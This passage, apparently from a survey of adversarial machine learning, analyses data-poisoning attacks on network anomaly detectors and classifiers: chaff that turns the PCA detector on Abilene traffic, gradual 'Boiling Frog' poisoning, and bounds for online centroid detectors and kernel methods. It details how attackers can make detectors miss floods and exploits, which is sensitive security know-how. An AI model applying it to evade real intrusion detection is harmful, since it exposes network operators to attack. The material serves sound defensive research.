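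Nelson assumes that the attacker controls some computers or a router at the node where the flood will enter. The attacker can add traffic there, but he cannot delay or discard anyone else's traffic or falsify the volume reports. Nelson tested three kinds of chaff, which require different amounts of knowledge:

- Uninformed: the attacker knows nothing about current traffic. In each slot he decides at random whether to send chaff, and he always sends the same amount.
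- Locally informed: the attacker can measure the volume x on the entry link he uses. He sends (max{0, x − α})^θ units, where α is typically the average volume and θ controls the strength of the attack. He therefore sends nothing in quiet slots and the most in the busiest ones.
- Globally informed: the attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can inject chaff anywhere. Nelson considers this impossible in practice and uses it to find the limits of this kind of attack.

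In the globally informed attack, the attacker chooses chaff within a fixed total so that the retrained detector accepts the largest possible flood. Nelson could not solve this problem directly, so he simplified it to maximising the length of (X + A)r, where X is the table of centred link volumes, A is the chaff and r marks the links on the target flow. The simplification assumes that the normal patterns all have equal variance, which he admits is not true of real traffic.

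In the solution, the attacker adds chaff only to the target flow. Poisoning one of the very large flows that dominate PCA's directions, then sending the flood along a smaller flow that shares some of its links, would not work better. According to Nelson's analysis, global knowledge helps the attacker only in deciding when to send chaff and how much.

### Replacing the variance with the MAD

PCA measures spread by the standard deviation, which a single bad value can ruin. Robust versions of PCA still search for the direction of largest spread but change the measure:

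v = the unit vector w that maximises S(w·(x₁ − c), …, w·(x_T − c)),

where x₁ to x_T are the link measurements, c is their estimated centre and S is a robust measure of spread. Statisticians call this projection pursuit, because the method projects the data onto one direction after another in pursuit of the best one. The group had already checked that simply keeping more directions in ordinary PCA does not stop the attacks.

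ANTIDOTE uses the rescaled MAD for S. It uses the geometric median, which Nelson calls the spatial median, as the centre instead of the mean.

No formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for it with PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Christophe Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-GRID starts from the axis of the first link. It takes the plane that contains its current best direction and one of the link axes, tries a grid of evenly spaced angles in that plane, and keeps the direction with the largest MAD. It then does the same with the next axis, until it has covered all 54. After each full pass it halves the range of angles, so later passes search more finely around the best direction so far. After choosing a direction, it removes the data's component along that direction and searches for the next one.

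Nelson compared several algorithms of this type and found PCA-GRID the most resilient to his poisoning attacks. He stresses, however, that the search is only an approximation and that the robustness comes from the quantity it maximises.

The Q-statistic threshold also had to be replaced, because it was far too low for PCA-GRID's residuals and would have flagged too much legitimate traffic. PCA-GRID largely ignores rare, large swings in traffic, so they stay in the residual and give its distribution a much longer tail than a normal one. Nelson instead fits a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, to the squared lengths of the residuals. He estimates its centre with the median and its scale with the MAD, then sets the threshold at a high quantile of the fitted distribution. The 99.9% quantile of a Laplace distribution is about 9 MADs above the median,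 compared with 4.6 for a normal distribution.

Like the earlier threshold at the median plus five MADs, this one has a breakdown point of one half, but it can still move a long way before it breaks down. Nelson does not calculate how far, but suppose the squared residuals follow a Laplace distribution and the attacker can push a share of them far above the rest. A threshold set at the 99.9% quantile then moves 20% farther from the clean median if the attacker controls a tenth of the slots, and 77% farther if the attacker controls a quarter. At 40%, the distance is three and a half times the original. These are squared lengths, so the largest flood that can pass grows by less, roughly 10%, 33% and 87%, even if the attacker doesn't turn any of the directions.

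### What breakdown means for a direction

Nelson argues that the directions are robust by relying on a theorem that a projection-pursuit estimator has the same breakdown point as the spread measure it maximises. Croux and Ruiz-Gazen (2005), in *High breakdown estimators for principal components*, attribute the theorem to Guoying Li and Zhonglian Chen, who proved it in 1985. With the MAD, the breakdown point is 50%, the highest possible. Croux and Ruiz-Gazen derived the estimator's influence functions and proposed a fast version with the highest possible breakdown point in finite samples. PCA-GRID is a different algorithm, and Nelson gives no separate breakdown point for it.

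The theorem is easy to understand for the amount of spread. The largest MAD over all directions can become infinite only if the MAD in some direction does, and an attacker must corrupt half the data to cause that. But a direction is a vector of length 1, so it cannot become infinite. An attacker can turn it by at most 90°, since turning it by 180° gives the same line. Nelson describes the breakdown point as the share of the data an adversary needs "in order to arbitrarily change an estimator", but he does not explain what that means for a direction.

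A natural definition of the breakdown point for a learned direction is the smallest contamination fraction at which the attacker can turn that direction by 90°. For ordinary PCA this fraction is zero, because one sufficiently extreme measurement along the target flow is enough. For the MAD version it depends on the uncontaminated traffic and can be far below one half.

Suppose the honest data are normal in two dimensions and the spread along direction A is r times the spread along direction B. The attacker wants the detector to learn B instead of A. In the gross-error model he controls a share ε of the points completely, so he can put them all on the B axis, a moderate distance from the centre. These points raise the MAD along B, where they lie on the outside, and lower it along A, where they all sit exactly at the centre.

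With ε = 10%, the attacker does best by placing the poisoned points about 0.9 standard deviations from the centre along B. This raises the MAD along B by 14% and lowers the MAD along A by 13%. If A was less than about 1.3 times as wide as B, B now has the larger MAD and the learned direction turns by 90°. The same calculation gives the limits for other contamination fractions.

| Contamination fraction | Largest ratio r at which the directions swap |
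|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 9 |
| 50% | any |

By this definition, the 50% figure holds only when one pattern is vastly wider than the next. A detector that keeps four directions depends on the ratio between the widths of the fourth and fifth patterns, which is not guaranteed to be large. If the fourth is 30% wider than the fifth, an attacker with complete control of about a tenth of the measurements can replace the fourth direction with one he chooses. The spread estimates remain finite throughout, so this does not contradict Li and Chen's theorem.

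### One poisoned week on Abilene

Nelson had about six months of Abilene data, divided into weeks of 2,016 five-minute slots. For the single-week experiments, he used two consecutive weeks from August 2004, one for training and the other for testing. He chose them because the PCA detector missed the fewest attacks in those weeks, so the results show what poisoning does to the detector at its best.

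He poisoned one flow at a time, trained the detector on the poisoned week, and simulated floods along the same flow in the test week. Each simulated flood replaced the flow's volume in one slot with a fixed value, 1.5 times the anomaly cutoff that Lakhina and colleagues had used. Repeating this for every slot and every flow gave 144 × 2,016 = 290,304 simulated floods for each setting. The false negative rate is the share of these floods that the detector failed to flag.

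Using the same volume for every flow makes the detectors easy to compare, but Nelson notes that this is a simplification. Estimating false alarms was harder because the real data may contain unlabelled anomalies. He compared each flow with a smoothed version of itself and counted a slot as harmless unless the difference was among the flow's largest 1%.

Without poisoning, the PCA detector missed 3.67% of the floods. Nelson measured the chaff by how much it raised the mean volume on the links along the target flow. When locally informed chaff raised that mean by 10%, the detector missed 28% of the floods. With globally informed chaff, it missed 38% at the same 10% rise and about 90% at a 30% rise. Uninformed chaff did the least damage. Nelson thinks a 30% rise would probably attract attention, so he considers the locally informed attack the better choice for a real attacker.

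A high false negative rate could mean only that poisoning had raised the threshold, which the owner could lower again. Nelson checked this by trying every threshold and plotting the share of floods detected against the false alarm rate. With 10% locally informed chaff, the whole curve was much worse, and with 20% it was close to that of random guessing. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the PCA detector, because its directions were wrong.

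ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA at each level of locally informed chaff. At 10% chaff, that is roughly 14% of floods, still nearly four times the miss rate of the unpoisoned PCA detector. Its curve of detections against false alarms stayed close to ideal at that level. Without poisoning it did slightly worse than PCA, but it was already better at 5% chaff. It also did better on most individual flows, and where PCA did better, both performed well.

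Nelson also plotted how the first direction changed for one target flow under 35% globally informed chaff. PCA's direction swung sharply towards the target flow, while ANTIDOTE's turned only slightly. He left some of the poisoned slots out of the plot because they lay so far from the rest of the data. The MAD was designed to ignore gross errors of this kind.

These results are good evidence that replacing the variance with the MAD helps against the attacks Nelson tested. They are much weaker evidence for the 50% figure, because the experiments measured chaff by volume, whereas the breakdown point is based on the fraction of slots contaminated.

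### Chaff volume and contaminated slots

The locally informed attacker sends chaff whenever the volume on his entry link is above average. If volumes are symmetric around their average, that happens in half the slots. The strength parameter θ changes how much he sends but not when. An attack that raises the mean link volume by 1% therefore contaminates as many slots as one that raises it by 50%, about 1,008 of the 2,016.

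Nelson does not convert his chaff levels into contamination fractions, but nearly all of the locally informed attacks would have the same fraction, at or near ANTIDOTE's breakdown point. The breakdown point cannot explain why ANTIDOTE held up in these experiments, because it offers no guarantee once half the slots are contaminated. It also cannot explain why evasion became more frequent as chaff increased, because the share of contaminated slots hardly changed.

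Adding 10% to a link's volume also requires a large change in a single flow. The network has 54 links and 144 flows, and each flow crosses 4.5 links on average, so an average link carries 12 flows. To raise the volume on such a link by 10% using only one flow of average size, the attacker has to add 1.2 times that flow's normal volume. If he sends the chaff in half the slots, the flow switches between its normal volume and 3.4 times that volume. Real flows vary greatly in size, so this is only a rough guide.

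The way the chaff is distributed over the slots helps explain ANTIDOTE's results. The table below comes from a simple model rather than from Nelson's data. Honest traffic along the target flow is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and in every case with chaff the attacker sends the same total volume, an average of 4 units per slot. The MAD is rescaled so that it also equals 1 when there is no chaff.

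| Where the chaff goes | Share of slots | Standard deviation | Rescaled MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chaff | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80 units in a few random slots | 5% | 17.5 | 1.1 |
| Ten times the excess over the mean, in busy slots | 50% | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 units in random slots | 50% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 units in every slot | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The chaff in the third row resembles Nelson's locally informed attack. It contaminates half the slots, but the MAD only slightly more than doubles, while the standard deviation rises almost sevenfold. The quiet half of the week is untouched, so it still accurately shows the honest spread below the median. In the busy half, many slots are only a little above average and receive little chaff. The MAD grows without bound as the attack gets stronger, but very slowly. At ten times the strength, with an average of 40 units of chaff per slot, it is still only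 about 3.5.

The row with 5% of slots is the case the breakdown point was designed for. An attacker who wants to turn PCA's directions with as little chaff as possible would concentrate it in a few slots like this, so a detector built on the MAD does best against the attacks that are most efficient against PCA.

In the last row, the attacker contaminates every slot, which moves the centre by 4 units but changes neither measure of spread. To hide a flood this way, he has to send chaff all week at a volume comparable to the flood. When he stops, normal traffic will be 4 units below the learned centre and might set off false alarms. Contaminating 100% of the slots can therefore be less useful to him than contaminating 50%.

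### Poison designed for a different detector

The chaff in the table's fourth row, added in equal amounts to a random half of the slots, raises the MAD more than the standard deviation. It splits the traffic along the target flow into two equal groups, 8 units apart. The median falls between them, so most measurements are about 4 units from it. The MAD and the standard deviation are therefore both close to 4, but rescaling multiplies the MAD by 1.48.

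Nelson's uninformed attack sends chaff of this kind, and he found it as effective against ANTIDOTE as against PCA. He gives the similar reason that when roughly half the data shift by a constant amount, any subspace method will have trouble telling the original traffic from the shifted traffic. The proof that no translation-equivariant estimate can have a breakdown point above one half relies on the same ambiguity.

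The effect was small in his experiments compared with what informed chaff did to PCA, but it reversed the ranking of the attacks. Globally informed chaff, the most damaging against PCA, was the least damaging against ANTIDOTE. Nelson points out that he had optimised it against PCA. It maximises a sum of squares, which ANTIDOTE does not use.

ANTIDOTE's advantage therefore comes partly from facing attacks that Nelson designed for another detector. The group itself holds that an attacker probably knows which learning algorithm the defender uses. An attacker who knew about the MAD would have no reason to send most of his chaff in the busiest slots.

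In the earlier example, the dominant pattern has a standard deviation of 10 and the target flow has one of 1. Random chaff in half the slots turns PCA's direction once it averages about 9.9 units per slot, but it turns the robust, MAD-based direction at only 6.7 units. If the attacker used only 40% of the slots, the rescaled MAD along his flow could never exceed 2.9, however much he sent. His flow could then not replace the dominant pattern completely, though the learned direction could still turn part of the way towards it. The MAD-based detector offers this protection only when the attacker uses fewer than half the slots, and he can use more without increasing his total volume by dividing the same chaff among them.

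This two-dimensional example does not predict how often such an attack would succeed on the real network. Abilene has 54 links and four retained directions, honest traffic is not normally distributed, and the threshold changes with the directions. Measuring the success rate would require running an attack optimised against ANTIDOTE on the Abilene data, varying the number of contaminated slots and the volume of chaff separately.

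Nelson leaves open what the worst poisoning attack against ANTIDOTE is, what strategies the attacker and defender would settle on if each anticipated the other, and how ANTIDOTE's measured performance compares with that outcome. He doubts that any poisoning strategy could completely degrade the detector, because it is built on robust estimators. This is reasonable if the attacker can alter only a minority of the slots, but Nelson's uninformed attacker, who knows nothing about the traffic, already sends chaff in about half of them.

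## Poisoning spread over repeated retraining

A breakdown point covers only one training set, but a detector that retrains weekly gives the attacker a new chance each time. When last week's model filters this week's data, an attacker who has shifted the model a little has also shifted the filter. The filter still restricts the attacker, because it discards extreme values. Which effect is stronger depends on which data the detector keeps and discards, and on how much honest traffic arrives with the poison.

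### A ball that keeps all its data

Nelson's 2005 master's thesis works out the simplest case. The detector is a ball of fixed radius R around the mean of the training data. Each retraining adds the new points that fall inside the current ball to the training data and never removes old points. The attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data once the attack begins.

The displacement D is the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii of the ball. If the attacker's target lies two radii outside the edge, he needs a displacement of 2. He places his points just inside the edge, in line with the target, and has to decide how many to add at each retraining. Nelson showed that this is the same problem as stacking blocks to reach as far as possible over a precipice, though a short calculation also gives the answer.

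1. Let n₀ = N be the number of clean points at the start, and let nₜ be the size of the training set after retraining t. The new points all lie one radius ahead of the old centre, so the centre moves by 1 − nₜ₋₁/nₜ radii.
2. Over T retrainings, the displacement is therefore T minus the sum of the ratios nₜ₋₁/nₜ.
3. If the attacker adds M points in total, the product of these ratios is always N/(N + M). For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when all the ratios are equal. The best attack therefore enlarges the training set by the same factor each time and moves the ball by D/T radii each time.
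4. Solving for M gives M = N(1 − D/T)^(−T) − N. This falls as T grows, but never below N(e^D − 1).

The table gives the number of attack points for a ball that starts with 1,000 clean points.

| Displacement | Points needed, 10 retrainings | Points needed, unlimited retrainings | Poisoned share of the final training set (unlimited retrainings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 105 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 670 | 649 | 39% |
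| 1 | 1,868 | 1,718 | 63% |
| 3 | about 34,400 | 19,086 | 95% |

To move the ball three radii over ten retrainings, the attacker adds 429 points the first time and about 10,600 the last time. With only one retraining, he could not move it a full radius, however many points he added.

The mean is hard to move here, despite its breakdown point of zero, because the ball excludes any point more than one radius from its centre. The first poisoned point can therefore move a mean of 1,000 points by at most 1/1,001 of a radius, and each later point can move it less because the training set keeps growing. Nelson concludes that trimmed means are hard to poison when they accumulate data in this way.

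However, the exponential growth protects only against distant targets. For a displacement of 0.1, the bound is barely higher than the 100 points that simple proportion would give.

The ball also becomes slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, because the bound applies to all data, including harmless data. Suppose a detector has stored a year of five-minute measurements, 104,832 in all, and normal traffic then shifts by one radius. The centre needs at least 180,000 more measurements, or about 89 weeks, to catch up. Until then, the detector will flag a good deal of harmless traffic. Nelson acknowledges that this makes the retraining policy unrealistic, and that an attacker would rarely control all the new data.

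### Detectors that discard old data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, replaced both assumptions. (They published a journal version in 2012.) Their detector is the same ball, but it stores a fixed number of points, n, and updates its centre after every accepted point. Each new point pushes out an old one, and they compare four rules for choosing which:

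- Oldest-out removes the point that has been in the training set longest.
- Random-out removes a point at random.
- Nearest-out removes the point most similar to the new one.
- Average-out subtracts a point equal to the current mean, so the detector only has to store the mean.

Suppose first that the attacker still supplies all the new data. Under average-out, each of his points moves the centre by exactly 1/n of a radius, because every new point has the same weight. After i points, the centre has moved i/n of a radius. Random-out gives the same result on average. The number of points the attacker needs now grows in proportion to the distance instead of exponentially. Kloft and Laskov conclude that such a detector is not secure.

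They treat oldest-out as essentially equivalent, but it is easier to attack. At first, it removes only honest points from around the original centre, so each replacement moves the mean by more than 1/n of a radius. In the long run, the same attack moves the ball two radii for every n points instead of one radius.

| Points the detector removes | Attack points for D = 1 | Attack points for D = 3 |
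|---|---|---|
| None | 1,718 | 19,086 |
| Average-out, or random-out on average | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Oldest-out | about 690 | about 1,670 |

These figures are for a detector that stores 1,000 points, or starts with 1,000 if it never removes any. Storing more points slows the attack proportionally but also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in the data.

Under nearest-out, a poisoned point can only replace a stored point close to it, so it moves the mean less. The attacker's best reply is to check, for every stored point, how far in the attack direction he could place a new point that would still have it as its nearest neighbour. He then picks the replacement that moves the mean furthest in that direction. Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 normally distributed points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster in higher dimensions.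 With few dimensions, nearest-out resisted about as well as keeping all the data, but with many it did worse than average-out.

They explain the effect of dimension with a rough argument about volume. If n stored points divide the ball into n regions of equal size, each region has a radius of about n^(−1/d) times that of the ball, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points, this ratio is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.95 in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour may be almost the ball's full radius away, so the rule hardly restricts the attacker.

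### When honest traffic keeps arriving

Most attackers control only part of the incoming data. Kloft and Laskov next model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from honest users otherwise, so ν is the contamination fraction of an endless stream rather than of one training set. Kloft and Laskov use the average-out rule and assume for now that the detector accepts every honest point.

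Suppose the ball has already moved by D. An attack point pulls it forward by one radius (divided by n), while an honest point pulls it back by D on average, because honest points still centre on the original position. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

D = ν/(1 − ν).

This is the number of attack points per honest point. An attacker who sends one point for every ten honest ones can move the ball by at most a tenth of a radius, even if he continues forever. To move it one radius, he must send as many points as the honest sources do, and to move it three radii, he must send three times as many. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, because the attack fails even with infinite effort if ν is too small.

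In a simulation of 500,000 updates with ν = 5% and a store of 100,000 points, the displacement closely followed the formula's predicted curve towards its limit of 0.053.

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point fails once the ball has moved far enough that honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector then discards the points that would have pulled the ball back most strongly. If an attacker sends 20% of the traffic and the detector rejects half the honest points, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises to 33%, which lets him push the ball further and cause more rejections.

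Kloft and Laskov break this loop with a limit on false alarms. If the detector flags more than a share α of honest traffic, it returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while. The expected displacement is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

The formula simplifies to 1/((1 − ν)(1 − α)) − 1, in which ν and α are interchangeable. In the worst case, each percentage point of false alarms the owner tolerates helps the attacker as much as another percentage point of traffic.

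| Attacker's share of traffic (ν) | Limit with no false alarms | Limit with α = 0.5% | Limit with α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.238 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.316 |

To apply the cap, the owner needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate before the detector learns from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back, for example for 24 hours, and updating the model only if the rate is acceptable. In their experiments, they measured the rate on requests they knew to be harmless. An owner without such requests can see only how much traffic the detector flags, which also rises during a real attack or when normal traffic changes. If normal traffic has changed, the cap would stop the detector from learning when it most needs updating.

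### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their bounds on 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They generated 69 attacks from 20 classes with Metasploit, a security-testing tool. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. This representation has almost 17 million possible dimensions, but about 250 accounted for 99% of the variation.

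In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector that stored 250 requests and used the nearest-out rule. For every exploit, he succeeded after sending at most 35% as many requests as the training set held. The ball moved about half as fast as under average-out. Kloft and Laskov had expected the two rates to be similar because the data had so many dimensions, and they attribute the difference to approximations in building the requests.

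The approximations were necessary because the ideal attack point usually does not correspond to any real sequence of bytes. Each approximation consisted of pieces of genuine requests, joined in roughly the right proportions and placed in the body of a request type that does not need one. A server should ignore this body. The requests could become very long, so an alert owner might notice them.

Kloft and Laskov next calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. With 1,000 training requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, so the attacker would need to exceed a share of between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov argue that controlling this much traffic would be very expensive on a busy site. But on a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, an attacker could hide even the most distant exploit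 by sending just over 179 requests a day.

Nelson's exponential bound would help little at these distances, because every exploit was so close to the edge that this bound hardly differs from the one for average-out. To move a ball of 1,000 points by 0.179 radii, an attacker who supplied all the new data would need about 196 points if the detector kept everything and 179 under average-out. Nearly all the protection comes from the honest traffic that arrives during the attack.

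Kloft and Laskov ran the full attack for one of the most distant exploits, which targets the WebDAV feature of a Microsoft web server. It failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, consistent with the predicted critical share of 15.2%. Based on the false alarm rate in a related experiment, they recommended a cap of 0.5%, which would lower the predicted critical share only to 14.8%. The agreement is close, but the honest requests all came from the same small collection, so normal traffic did not change during the attack. On a real site, the centre would also move for harmless reasons, and an attacker could time the poison to add to that movement.

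### Boiling Frog attacks on the traffic detectors

Nelson tested gradual poisoning on the PCA subspace detector and on ANTIDOTE, its robust replacement. He called the attack Boiling Frog, after the story that a frog will not notice water heating slowly around it. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) use nearly the same name in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, a study of the limits of anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which predict the delay between computers.

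Nelson had to simulate the traffic for these experiments because the six months of Abilene data changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector often performed poorly even without poisoning. He fitted daily and weekly cycles to each flow, added normally distributed noise, and inserted occasional harmless bursts at random. The simulated traffic followed the same pattern every week, which is ideal for PCA. He reasoned that if poisoning worked on this traffic, it would probably work under more realistic conditions.

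Each week the attacker sent chaff in the busier slots, as in the locally informed attack on a single week. He increased the chaff so that average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The detector retrained weekly on the slots it had not flagged.

With 5% weekly growth, the false negative rate of the PCA detector rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. With 15% growth, it passed 70% in the same time. Even at 2% growth, it was above 50% after ten weeks. The detector's own filter provided little protection, rejecting only about 5% of the chaff on the three slower schedules. On the fastest schedule it rejected more at first, but after a month its rejection rate had fallen to the same level because the detector had learned to accept the chaff.

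Nelson points out that a single week of poisoning would have to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same 50% false negative rate. By its third week, the gradual attack needs almost as much chaff, because three weeks of 5% growth compound to nearly 16%, and the attacker has also sent chaff in the first two weeks. The gradual attack is stealthier, though, because traffic never jumps by 18% from one week to the next and most of the poison passes the filter.

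ANTIDOTE did much better. At 1% and 2% growth, it rejected about 9% of the chaff, and fewer than 20% of the simulated floods evaded it after ten weeks. The evasion rate eventually seemed to level off. At 5% and 15% growth, evasion increased for a few weeks and then declined, because ANTIDOTE rejected a growing share of the chaff as the volume rose.

The same filtering rule therefore had opposite effects on the two detectors. Once PCA's directions have turned, the next week's chaff looks more normal, so more of it stays in the training data. ANTIDOTE's directions turn less, so the chaff looks increasingly abnormal as it grows, and the detector discards it before retraining.

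An attacker could avoid the decline by no longer increasing the chaff when evasion reached its peak and launching the flood that week. The steady simulated traffic may also make ANTIDOTE look better than it would on real traffic. A detector can easily reject growing chaff when nothing else is growing, but real traffic also grows, and a detector that rejects growth could discard honest data. As in the single-week experiments, Nelson did not test chaff designed against the MAD.

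### Points, shares and growth rates

These results measure the attacker's effort in units that are hard to compare with a breakdown point. For example, suppose a ball starts with 1,000 clean points and never discards data. To move it by one radius, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs at least 1,718 points, at which point he has contributed 63% of the training set. If he supplies only half the new data, he can approach one radius with 50% of the training set. He has to be patient, because he gains by placing more of his points after the ball has already moved.

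Whether a detector should keep old data also depends on whether poisoning is measured by the number of points or by their share of the stream. If the number of points is the measure, the detector should never discard anything. But if the attacker controls a fixed share ν of the stream and the detector accepts all honest points, the attacker's limit is ν/(1 − ν) whether or not the detector keeps its old data. Keeping everything only delays the attacker. With ν = 10%, a ball that stores 1,000 points under average-out reaches 95% of the limit after about 3,300 arrivals, while a ball that starts with 1,000 points and keeps everything takes about 27,000. An owner who can keep the attacker's share low therefore loses little security by discarding old data, and the detector can then follow honest changes in traffic.

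Weekly growth in volume does not translate into either unit, because the attacker contaminates roughly half the slots each week on every schedule.

A guarantee for a single batch carries over to repeated retraining if the owner retrains each week without using earlier models or data. Suppose a detector estimates the centre of a network link's traffic with the median of the latest week only, and does not filter the data first. If the honest volumes are normally distributed and the attacker controls 10% of the measurements every week, the median can be off by at most 0.14 standard deviations in any week, apart from sampling error, and these errors do not accumulate.

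## Why a bounded parameter does not mean a safe decision

The breakdown point and the influence function both describe a model's parameters, such as a centre, a spread or a list of weights. An attacker cares about the model's decisions, especially whether the detector flags his flood. A small change in a parameter can be enough to change that decision, even though a much larger change can sometimes leave every decision the same. This is easiest to see in classifiers, which learn from examples with two labels.

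### Kernel classifiers with bounded influence

Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions under which a classifier has a bounded influence function. Their results cover several popular methods, including support vector machines and kernel logistic regression. These methods use a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The classifier computes a score f(x) from the similarities between x and the training examples, and the sign of the score decides the class. Training chooses the f that minimises

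average loss + λ‖f‖².

The loss penalises scores on the wrong side of zero, ‖f‖ measures the size of f, and the regularisation parameter λ sets how heavily training penalises that size.

The influence function is bounded if the loss is convex and smooth, its slope has an upper limit, the kernel is continuous and bounded, and λ is above zero. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives the bound as 2|L|₁‖k‖∞/λ, where |L|₁ is the steepest slope of the loss and ‖k‖∞ is the largest value of √k(x, x). The limit on the slope keeps an example's influence from growing indefinitely as it is more badly misclassified, and the limit on the kernel does the same as its inputs become more extreme. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), has ‖k‖∞ = 1, but polynomial kernels grow without limit as the inputs do.

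The hinge loss, the usual loss for a support vector machine, has a corner, so it does not meet the smoothness condition. Christmann and Van Messem later used a modified influence function to extend the results to losses with corners.

The same bound holds for larger amounts of contamination. It follows from an inequality that *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) uses for regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. If an attacker controls a fraction ε of the training data, f moves by at most 2ε|L|₁‖k‖∞/λ, wherever the attacker places that data. With a Gaussian kernel and the hinge loss, whose steepest slope is 1, no score can change by more than 2ε/λ.

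The bound does protect some decisions. With λ = 0.01 and 0.1% contamination, no score can change by more than 0.2, so every input with a clean score above 0.2 or below −0.2 keeps its class. At 1% contamination, the limit rises to 2. The hinge loss is zero once a score reaches 1 on the correct side, so many correctly classified inputs have scores near 1, and the bound no longer protects them.

Owners also tend to reduce λ as they collect more data. For regression, Christmann and Steinwart proved that predictions approach the best possible ones if λ shrinks to zero slowly enough as the sample grows. However, a tenfold reduction in λ raises the bound on the influence tenfold.

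### A flipped decision within the bound

Suppose a rare kind of attack makes up 0.5% of the training data, and its inputs are so unlike all the others that the kernel between them is practically zero. With the hinge loss and λ = 0.01, the score s for this kind of attack minimises 0.005(1 − s) + 0.01s², which gives s = 0.25. Positive scores mean "attack", so the classifier recognises it.

An attacker now adds identical inputs labelled as legitimate until they make up 1% of the training data. The score minimises 0.00495(1 − s) + 0.01(1 + s) + 0.01s², which gives s = −0.25, so the classifier accepts the attack every time. The score has moved by 0.5, a quarter of what the bound allows, and the scores of all other inputs have hardly changed.

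The breakdown point is an even worse measure here. With the hinge loss, the training objective is exactly 1 at f = 0 whatever the training data are, so the trained f always satisfies λ‖f‖² ≤ 1. With λ = 0.01, ‖f‖ is at most 10 even if the attacker writes the entire training set. If breakdown means that ‖f‖ becomes infinite, this classifier never breaks down. Yet an attacker who reverses every label turns f into −f, which has the same norm and gives the opposite answer for every input.

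### When finite weights do go with useful decisions

In some classifiers the size of f is a good warning sign. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, studied a version that ignores the worst-fitting share μ of the training examples. A second parameter, ν, helps determine how many examples the classifier relies on. If r is the share of the smaller class in the clean data, f stays bounded under a share μ of arbitrary replacements when μ < r/2 and

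ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).

The first condition is there because an attacker who can replace half of the smaller class can decide what that class looks like. It is strict for security data, where attacks are usually rare. If attacks make up 5% of the training set, μ must stay below 2.5%.

Kanamori and colleagues tested the second condition on two interleaved spirals of points. They replaced part of one class with random outliers, trained the classifier, and recorded the largest size of f and the largest test error over 30 repetitions. With a Gaussian kernel, f became large when the settings violated the inequality, and the error approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. With a linear kernel, the error was high even when f stayed bounded, because no straight line separates two spirals. In the worst case it exceeded 50%. A bound on f therefore helps only if the classifier was useful to begin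 with, and even then it does not show which decisions the outliers can change.

### A test that every classifier passes

In his 2010 thesis, Nelson advised designers to look for a bounded influence function. In *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) argue that this test is inadequate for classifiers because, if either the data or the parameters are bounded, it counts every classifier as robust, including one that poisoning can completely reverse.

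A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin classifies an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights. Only the direction of w affects the decisions, so we can rescale w to length 1 without changing them. Poisoned training data can then move w by at most 2, but a move of 2 turns w into −w, which reverses every decision. Without the rescaling, an attacker could make w a million times longer, which would count as enormous damage if we measured damage by how far w moves, but would change no decisions.

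The squared loss is another example. In regression, an attacker can move a squared-loss fit arbitrarily far with one extreme response. In classification, the same loss has a bounded influence function, as Kanamori and colleagues report from the 2004 paper, because the labels can only be +1 or −1 and so no response can be extreme.

The objection always holds for the breakdown point, because a bounded parameter cannot become infinite. It needs a small qualification for the influence function, which measures a rate of change, because a bounded quantity can still change infinitely fast. If a link carries either 5 or 15 gigabytes in every slot, a tiny amount of poison can move the median from one value to the other. In that case, the influence on the median is infinite even though every volume is finite.

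### Measuring the turn of the boundary

Nelson, Biggio and Laskov propose measuring the damage to the classifier's error instead. Learning theory usually splits the error of a trained classifier, beyond the error no method can avoid, into two parts. The approximation error arises because even the best rule the method can express may be imperfect. The estimation error arises because the method has only a finite sample from which to find that rule. They add a robustness term, the extra error from training on poisoned data instead of clean data:

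excess error = approximation error + estimation error + robustness error.

Poisoning can increase the error only on inputs where the clean and poisoned classifiers disagree, so the share of such inputs is an upper bound on the robustness error. If poisoning turns the boundary of a linear classifier through the origin by an angle θ, the two classifiers disagree on inputs in the two wedges between the old boundary and the new one. If inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, the wedges contain a share θ/π of them. The measure is the expected value of θ/π. A turn of 36 degrees gives a value of 0.2, and a complete reversal gives 1.

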